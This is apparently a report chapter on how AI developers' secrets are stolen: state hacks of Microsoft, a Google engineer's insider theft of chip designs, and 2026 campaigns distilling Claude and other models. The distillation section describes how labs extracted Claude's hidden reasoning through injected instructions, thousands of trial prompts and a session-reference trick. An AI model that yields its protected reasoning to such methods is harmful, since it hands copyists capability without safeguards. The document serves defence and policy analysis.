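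The intruders got from a test account to executives' inboxes by taking over an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate network. They created new applications and used the old one to give the new ones permission to read mailboxes. Intruders who set up applications like these can often keep their access after the victim closes the account they first broke into.

The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft's security team found it in the company's logs on 12 January 2024. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said that the group, Midnight Blizzard, had copied emails and attachments from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The intruders had first looked for what Microsoft knew about them, which would be useful to a spy preparing another operation.

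Microsoft had no evidence at that point that the group had reached any source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had got into source code repositories and internal systems, and was using passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft. The group had also stepped up its attacks after Microsoft exposed it. The volume of some attacks, including password spraying, was as much as ten times higher in February than in January.

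### The three intrusions side by side

| | Lapsus$ | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Gang that included teenagers | Group linked to China | Russia's SVR |
| Way in | One employee account | Tokens forged with a stolen key | Guessed password on a test account |
| Time before discovery | Not published | A month or more | About seven weeks |
| Who noticed | Microsoft, helped by the gang's boast | The State Department | Microsoft |
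| What it took | 37 GB of source code | Emails from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Emails of leaders, security and legal staff, then access to source code |
| What it did with it | Published it | Probably used it as intelligence on US policy towards China | Looked for what Microsoft knew about it, then broke into more systems |
| Afterwards | Its public channel went quiet within two weeks | Tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes | Attacked up to ten times as heavily |

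### Sophistication or persistence?

These cases give little support to the common claim that states differ from criminals in sophistication, if that means the skill needed to get in. The SVR, one of the most capable intelligence services in the world, got in by guessing a password. In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*, Joyce (2023), who had served on the Board, remarked that the gangs had beaten some of the best-defended companies with cheap, well-known techniques. Some gangs were also inventive. One broke into a support contractor's computer to reach the contractor's client, a service provider, and through it the provider's customers.

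Storm-0558 is the most likely of the three groups to have been truly sophisticated. The FBI rated it highly, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA pointed to its knowledge of identity systems. How the group got the key is unknown, so it is hard to judge how much skill the theft took. If the key was in a debugging folder, the group needed a stolen account and the knowledge to recognise the key. Taking it from the signing system itself would have taken extraordinary skill. Microsoft found no sign of such a break-in, but it also lacked the logs to show how the key was taken. The key would have been much less useful if Microsoft had retired it and had not left out a check on business accounts. Microsoft speculates that the group discovered the missing check by trial and error.

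Both state groups put much of their skill into staying hidden. Storm-0558 sometimes worked from servers near its targets, and Microsoft thinks it deliberately limited the number of mailboxes it opened, weighing what it could learn against the risk of being noticed. Lapsus$, by contrast, held public polls on whom to attack next. But it was noisy even for a criminal gang, so comparing it with the state groups exaggerates the difference between criminals and states. Ransomware gangs also stay quiet until they make their demands.

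Criminal gangs can also return to the same victim, as Lapsus$ did when it broke into the phone company T-Mobile several times in one month. The groups differed in how they responded to setbacks. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Lapsus$ put T-Mobile's source code on a rented server without a backup and lost it when the FBI seized the server. The gang tried to download the code again, but its access no longer worked, and its leader dismissed the loss. When Microsoft cancelled Storm-0558's stolen key, the group turned to phishing almost at once, targeting the mailboxes it had just lost access to.

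The groups differ most clearly in how they chose their targets. Storm-0558 could have read almost anyone's email, and it picked people who dealt with China shortly before an important visit. Microsoft says that Midnight Blizzard's objectives "rarely change". Lapsus$ favoured source code but didn't much care whose, and the Cyber Safety Review Board described some of the gangs' attacks as "smash-and-grab" raids that missed more valuable data. A group that wants a particular ambassador's email or a particular AI model won't be deterred because another company is easier to attack.

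Three cases can't settle the argument, especially as the best state operations may never become public. They support the conclusion that states often succeed without using their best techniques, but not that states lack such techniques. An intelligence service has good reason to save a zero-day for a target it can't breach by guessing a password.

### BRICKSTORM: 393 days on average

A campaign that came to light in 2025 showed more technical skill and far more patience. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe break-ins at American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and online software providers, which Google's security consultants at Mandiant had investigated since March of that year. They suspect groups linked to China. The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average.

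They managed this partly by hiding a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. Such devices can't run the usual security software, and many companies don't have a full list of them. In at least two cases the intruders copied a virtual machine that held important credentials or login data. They never switched the copy on, so they could take files from it without its security tools running.

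In at least one case, the intruders got in with a zero-day. In many others, investigators could not tell how they got in because the logs from that time had expired. The intruders downloaded code repositories and read the email of developers, administrators and people whose work related to China's interests. Yoder and colleagues think that the stolen data could help the groups find new zero-days, and that the software providers offered a way into their customers' systems. After one victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor that was set to stay dormant for months, so a few quiet weeks would not have shown that the incident was over.

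### What a company guarding a model can take from this

Midnight Blizzard went from a forgotten test account to executives' email and then to source code. At an AI company, a similar path could lead to the model weights or research secrets, even if the main server were well guarded. The remedies are routine. Every account needs a second factor, including old and unimportant ones, and the company has to find and remove unused privileges. Staff should keep passwords out of email, and if an intruder has copied their email, the company should immediately change every secret in it. After the intrusion, Microsoft decided to bring its old systems up to current standards even where that disrupted the business, writing that against attackers with a state's funding "the traditional sort of calculus is simply no longer sufficient".

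Buying another company can let an intruder into the buyer's network. The Board warned that attackers may target a firm after its purchase is announced but before it is completed, when the firm's security may be weaker than the buyer's. An AI company that buys a start-up would be wise to examine the start-up's laptops before connecting them to its own network.

Logs matter more against patient intruders, and companies tend to delete them too early. The Board wanted cloud providers to keep customers' access logs for at least six months. If an intrusion were discovered after 393 days, six months of logs would miss about the first seven months. For signing keys, the Board wanted logs covering the whole time a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and it suggested keeping some of the most valuable records for ten years or longer. A developer could reasonably apply these longer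 periods to any record of who has read or copied the weights. Someone also has to review the logs. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had bought the log, written its own detection rule and followed up an alarm that it could easily have dismissed.

Dependence on a cloud provider is harder to deal with. The State Department's own login security did not help it in 2023, because a forged token skips the login. A developer that keeps its weights with a cloud provider relies on that provider's signing keys in the same way, though how much one stolen key would open varies. Amazon's cloud, for example, gives each customer's users separate keys and signs each request so that it authorises only one action. The customer also has to rely on what the provider chooses to tell it. For six months Microsoft left up a statement that it had found the probable cause of the theft and fixed the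 faults behind it, when it did not know how the key had got out.

Leaving the cloud may not improve security, since the developer would then have to defend its own identity system against the same groups, probably with a smaller team. It would do better to ensure that a valid token alone is never enough to release the weights. It could encrypt the stored copies with a key that only it holds, have its own staff approve any large transfer, and keep its own record of who has opened the files. These measures protect a model less while it is in use, because the weights then have to be readable on the provider's machines unless the chips can block the provider's access.

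## Theft by an insider: the Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, could steal from the company using his own login, whereas the intruders at Microsoft needed somebody else's login or a stolen key. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he looked for a job, and then for investors, in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which in American law means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

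### What he took and how it left

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps large groups of AI chips work together. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs, which the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) groups into seven categories. These cover Google's own AI chip (the TPU), the systems Google builds from TPUs and from the graphics chips it buys, the software that makes thousands of chips act as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. He took information about chips and computing systems, but no model weights.

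Such know-how can stay useful for longer than a stolen model, if the thief can get the chips. Expert witnesses for the prosecution said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google over ten years to develop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That may overstate the documents' value to anyone else. While Ding was job-hunting, a recruiter passed on one Chinese company's worry that Google's systems were so self-contained that Google engineers might not adapt elsewhere. Documents about those systems could be similarly hard to apply outside Google.

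Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network, but prosecutors said in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that this method evaded it. Such software often checks for known files or confidentiality labels, and a new PDF of pasted text may match no known file and carry no label.

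Prosecutors' count of the files grew from more than 500 to more than 1,000 as the case went on. Their final total was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

### A second career in China

According to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine that covers the Chinese economy, Ding began talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six companies without much success. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and he made his first upload, of 129 files, the same month. Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer in June, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), and he spent that winter in China helping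 it raise money.

Investors turned them down. One said the technical details needed more explanation. Prosecutors told the jury that when investors asked for more detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president as a referee but gave an email address that he controlled. When MiraclePlus asked the supposed vice-president for a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice changer. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him. On 24 November, while still on Google's payroll, he told an audience in Beijing that he had helped to build Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it".

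### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's activity on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files from China. Some contained information about employees, so the company suspected that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, and the investigator closed the case.

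The building's records showed Ding in his California office that day because he had asked a colleague to scan his badge there. Google had an alarm for staff whose badge scan and internet address showed different locations, so the scan could have set it off if he had also logged in from a visibly Chinese address.

Ding resigned on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google received a tip about the Beijing presentation. It cut off his access, searched his records and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 587 days old. Ding had no special tools, yet he went undetected for longer than the BRICKSTORM intruders, who stayed hidden for 393 days on average. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

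Google had kept the logs it needed to catch Ding, and would probably have done so on 8 December if the investigator had searched his full history instead of asking him about 66 files. The signed statement achieved little, because a form like this works on a careless employee but not on a spy, who will sign it anyway. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had sworn that he had deleted them.

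### Did he do it for China?

Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria interpreted the espionage law broadly. Courthouse News reported his ruling that prosecutors had only to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. They did not have to prove that the government had sponsored the theft or that Ding had handed anything over.

They pointed to his plans for Zhisuan. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match international computing power. He had told MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company, was ready to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan and provide computing power if the head of MiraclePlus also took part. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank.

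The defence said that Ding had taken notes for his own use and had started a business, and that the two were unconnected. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His lawyers also argued that the documents were not secrets in the legal sense. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made part of the content public. The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

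Chhabria's objection was mainly about timing. Ding's dealings with state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury had convicted him. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that downloading the files in December was part of the same crime. The judge said they had not put the December theft to the jury. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

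On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution for the seven thefts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gave $25,000. The maximum prison sentence was ten years on each count. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, citing the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product. Ding is appealing.

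In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The government used a law against trade-secret theft, which does not require proof that the thief worked for a government.

The acquittal matters to anyone counting state attacks, because Ding's theft was proven but espionage was not. It matters less to Google. If Lingang had invested, a state-owned company might have profited from Google's designs without any intelligence officer speaking to Ding. A defender has to stop the upload at a time when nobody, perhaps not even Ding, can tell where the files will end up two years later.

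### Why know-how is harder to contain than a model

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal library and could tell the software team about it. Ding said that he knew it completely and would rather talk about it once he was back in China. When asked whether it was confidential, he said that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential once they had left the job.

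He had a point, because no employer can make an engineer forget how a system works, and courts generally let people take their skills and experience to a new job. Even honest people are often unsure where experience ends and a trade secret begins, but a file of model weights is clearly not part of an engineer's experience.

Limits on how much data can leave a system are among the best defences for model weights, but they do almost nothing against a theft like Ding's because the files are so small. One of RAND's suggested limits would let ten gigabytes a year leave the system that holds a one-terabyte model. Prosecutors called 2,425 pages trade secrets. At 3,000 characters a page, these would take up about seven megabytes as plain text, so more than a thousand sets of that size would fit under the limit. Ding's screenshots made his files larger, but all 14,000 pages still averaged only about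 forty a day over the year.

Research secrets are also spread across code, documents and people's heads, and staff need them to do their work. If one in 10,000 of the people who could open Google's documents were willing to copy them for an outsider, that would be 16 people.

For these reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave research secrets their own five security levels. They think some companies might reasonably settle for level 2 on their secrets. Such a company should be clear about whether it is accepting the risk of another theft like Ding's, since level 2 on the scale for weights does not cover insiders.

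An insider can also steal secrets by recording conversations, which software that scans uploads would not detect. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and nobody appears to have publicly alleged a link to a foreign state.

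### How a state gets an insider

Ding seems to have acted on his own initiative, but a state can also recruit an insider, and its approach may look like a career opportunity. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name and a cover job at a science association to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, whom a Chinese university had invited to give a talk in 2017. Xu's side paid the engineer's expenses and a fee. Requests for technical details came later, when the FBI was already watching. An American court sentenced Xu to twenty years in 2022. Prosecutors could show an intelligence officer, payments and specific requests in Xu's case, but had none of these in Ding's.

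A state can coerce an employee through relatives at home, a debt or an affair. The employee may have an excellent record and be loyal to the company, but may be too frightened to report the threat. A security team that employees can approach without losing their job or visa is therefore a useful and inexpensive defence.

North Korea plants large numbers of IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies. They work under other people's names and send most of their pay to the state. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad. Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona. When a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in July 2025, the Justice Department said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million.

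The motive is mostly money, as in ordinary fraud, but a worker who takes a developer job for the salary also gets a login that can be used to copy the code. Some have copied code and demanded a ransom. The same government could just as easily tell one of them to stay quietly in the job and collect research.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise scams, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the worker used the name of a real American with a clean record. The company found out when the new employee's laptop began to load malicious software.

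Ordinary background checks look for signs of past dishonesty, such as convictions, bad debts and invented degrees, and are reasonably good at spotting people who may steal cash from an employer. But a state can choose a candidate with a clean record or give a candidate someone else's, and an employee who becomes disloyal after being hired had nothing to hide when the employer checked. When Google hired Ding, he had a master's degree from an American university and had worked at two chip-design companies. His talks with the recruiter began fifteen months after he joined Google, and his uploads began three years after he joined.

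### Vetting, and never working alone

The draft SL5 standard, a proposal for protecting models against the most capable states, sets out five tiers of staff vetting and a two-person rule that bars anyone from doing the most sensitive work alone. It says that vetting by a private company is probably not enough against such states.

That doubt is reasonable, because a company cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's name or easily check what someone did abroad, and American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Government investigators can do more, but they also miss people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow.

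The two-person rule assumes that vetting will sometimes fail. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If every copy needs two people, the state needs at least two of the 20 working for it, and the chance of that is about 1.7%.

This holds only if the cases are independent and the second person checks. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge was doing a favour for someone they knew, and people who work side by side for months do each other many favours. Rotating the pairs would help. The rule also works much better for model weights than for research secrets, because a company can require a second person when someone copies a model but not whenever an engineer opens a design document.

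### What it costs the staff who stay

An American AI company would do itself serious harm if it responded to a case like Ding's by distrusting Chinese employees, though that is the easiest response. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI scientists study and work, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had American ones.

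Screening staff for potential spies would flag far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom would steal for a state, and its screening method spots 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented and generous to the method, but it would still flag about 100 innocent people and only one or two thieves. Flagging people by nationality would be far less accurate, would miss recruits of other nationalities, and would in many cases break the law.

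The US government has already tried to counter this threat by focusing on one country. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged a series of academics of Chinese origin, and many of the cases failed. Anming Hu, a physics professor in Tennessee accused of hiding links to a Beijing university, was the first of these professors to stand trial, and a judge acquitted him on all six charges. An article carried by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the FBI's case against him weak. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

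Suspecting employees because of their origins can make insider theft more likely. A researcher who expects no promotion because of where she was born has more reason to listen to a recruiter and less reason to tell the security team about a threat to her parents. Controls that apply to everyone avoid most of this problem. Google could have caught Ding by reviewing large uploads to personal accounts, whoever made them, and by searching back through the logs after the first alarm.

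Restricting who can read which documents also applies to everyone, but it slows the work. Engineers solve problems faster when they can look up how another team solved them, which is presumably why so many people at Google could open these documents. A company could reasonably leave most of them open and restrict only the few that would save a rival years of work. It would first have to identify and label those documents. Ding's lawyers told the jury that nobody at Google seemed to understand the company's labels.

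## Copying a model through its public interface: the distillation campaigns

A rival can learn a good deal from an American AI model by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. It does not have to hire or hack anyone, whereas Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to copy its designs. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using this method on an industrial scale. Guards, vetting and limits on copying files would not have stopped the companies, because they were using a service that the developers sell to the public.

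### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the method distillation. They send prompts to a strong model (the teacher), save its answers, and train another model (the student) to give the same answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training the student means reducing this sum:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

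Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gave to that token. The token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the student gave it 90%. After training on enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, even on many questions that nobody asked the teacher.

Copyists want a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because the answer alone doesn't show the student model how to reach it. Developers try to hide this reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese labs obtained the hidden reasoning of Claude models anyway. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different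 trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Claude's interface gives developers a coded reference to the model's hidden reasoning, so that a later request can continue from where the last one stopped. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, exploited this feature by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into text.

Developers can also use the teacher model as a grader. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, had Claude score other models' answers and filter Zhipu's own training data.

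### What the copy lacks

In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher's weights. RAND uses "model extraction" for a different and much harder attack that aims to obtain the weights, although Lawfare uses the term for distillation too. An attacker using distillation still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how to train it. The copy is also likely to be weakest on tasks the attacker's prompts did not cover.

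Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign companies of large-scale distillation in an April 2026 memo. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he worried they "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost. Both can be true if buyers judge a model by the tasks the copyist chose to imitate.

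A distilled model mostly lacks the original's safeguards. Someone who steals a model's weights has to train the refusals out, but someone who distils the model can leave them out of the training data. Anthropic adds that a distilled model can help its owner work towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges hardly touched those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements from the experiments behind the claim.

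Distillation is easier to notice than theft because every question passes through the developer's own servers, and the attacker has to return whenever there is a better model to copy. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of conducting these campaigns. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They called distillation the core of the companies'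 development strategy.

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies had to disguise where their requests came from. They sent them through cloud providers, through services that pass requests on to many models and strip out details about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk to keep costs down.

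The agencies recommended that AI companies watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copyists so that the answers are less useful for training. They also recommended that companies share what they find with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over many services may look small to each of them.

Anthropic's figures are more precise. In February it attributed 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with more than 13 million from MiniMax. By September its count was much higher.

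| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Extracting Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Secretly answering Kimi customers with Claude, and saving some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude, and extracting its reasoning |
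| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Extracting and cleaning up reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, which obscures how active DeepSeek was. It averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate and over half of Alibaba's. Not every exchange was a training example, since Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work and Moonshot used it to serve customers.

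Anthropic had reported an earlier figure for Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, the figure was more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one for the 151 million figure, so the two figures can't be added together.

Anthropic's count comes from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Its list also differs from the government's in including Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. On 30 September OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

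### A problem with the dates

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost, in January 2025. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not yet exist when R1 was released.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before R1? |
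| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any product name. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025.

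At least one of the dates, the list of models or the stated purpose must be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, which included a new R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3 later that year, but that would not resolve the conflict over the date.

Despite the error, DeepSeek could still have copied from GPT-4o in late 2024, and Anthropic's evidence from July 2026 doesn't depend on this list. But the error weakens the agencies' claim about cost. They call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so eight of the twelve models cannot have supplied data for that model. DeepSeek had already written in the report that the figure covered only the final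 training run, not earlier research.

The agencies' claim about Moonshot also lacks public support. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Anthropic reports that Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The company says only one distillation case involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. When officials first accused Moonshot over K3, researchers complained that there was no proof of copying (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

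### Companies or the state?

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they see a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know about the campaigns.

The agencies claim only that the Chinese government knew of the practice. It could have known and ignored it, quietly approved of it, paid for it or ordered it. For the later campaigns, even knowledge means little, because officials in Beijing could hardly have been unaware of the allegations after Anthropic's accusations in February and the White House memo in April. Evidence that they knew in 2024, or had asked for particular capabilities, would be a much stronger sign of state involvement.

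The companies have commercial motives of their own. They sell access to models, and catching up cheaply lets them compete on price. Fortune (2026) put Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable.

Some of Anthropic's findings also fit badly with a campaign run by a state. Moonshot passed Claude a user's request containing surveillance footage of one person, from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside army facilities. Anthropic thinks the user probably worked with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded live passwords for a Russian government database and details of a Chinese police system. An intelligence service running these operations would surely have stopped its own side's secrets from going to an American company, so commercial carelessness seems a better explanation.

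The campaigns are hard to place on RAND's scale of attackers. A capable OC3 team could carry them out, since the methods need no zero-days or spies, but the scale of use suggests a larger budget. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output (an invented figure) and it paid Fable's list price, the bill would be about $7.6 million, which is within the budget of an OC4 operation. Alibaba probably paid much less, because its campaign targeted Opus and the accounts were fraudulent. The companies also have something like an OC4 attacker's legal cover, as long as Beijing does not prosecute them for breaking an American firm's rules.

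These companies don't behave quite like either criminals or states. They can put what they take straight into a product, whereas a gang that stole a model would struggle to find a buyer. Unlike most gangs, they also keep returning to the same few targets. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. But good defences can push them towards easier targets, as happens with ordinary criminals. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, which its staff judged to have weaker safeguards.

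### "A common practice"

China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Neither the ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had answered the specific allegations by 10 September, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to Reuters in June either. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) gave a longer reply. It called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

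In July, China's Ministry of Commerce pointed out in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that Chinese models were appearing at nearly the same time as American ones, which implies that there was no time to copy. This is a fair argument that the Chinese models were not built entirely by distillation, but a developer can add a late round of training on a rival's answers in weeks. Introducing its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET noted another weakness: the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

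The ministry is right that distillation is widespread. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful.

The dispute is over permission. Moonshot publishes the weights of K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a competing model and bar companies in China from using it at all. The Commerce Ministry considers such geographic limits unfair. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, not theft in the ordinary sense, and *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation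 in June 2026. But if the proxies used stolen credit cards and other people's access keys, as Anthropic says, that is fraud whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

American developers are also in an awkward position to object to copying without permission. In its coverage of the February accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

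### Defending a service that anyone can buy

A developer can protect its model's weights by giving very few people access to them, but it can't restrict the model's answers as tightly because it sells them. It has to decide which customers are using those answers to copy the model, and wrongly flagging a customer harms someone honest.

Identity checks are the most direct measure. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. The checks also affect legitimate users who are travelling, use a VPN for privacy or lack the right documents. They do little against a stolen access key, because the key belongs to a real company that has already passed them.

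Patterns of use can reveal what an identity check misses. The three agencies suggest looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions that carry a whole company's traffic. However, a start-up looks much the same on the day it launches a product, and the campaigns do not always stand out. Anthropic's figures work out to about 280 exchanges a day through each of the 273 accounts in Zhipu's reasoning pipeline. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, which is fewer than six a day per account and less than many people send a chatbot in a morning.

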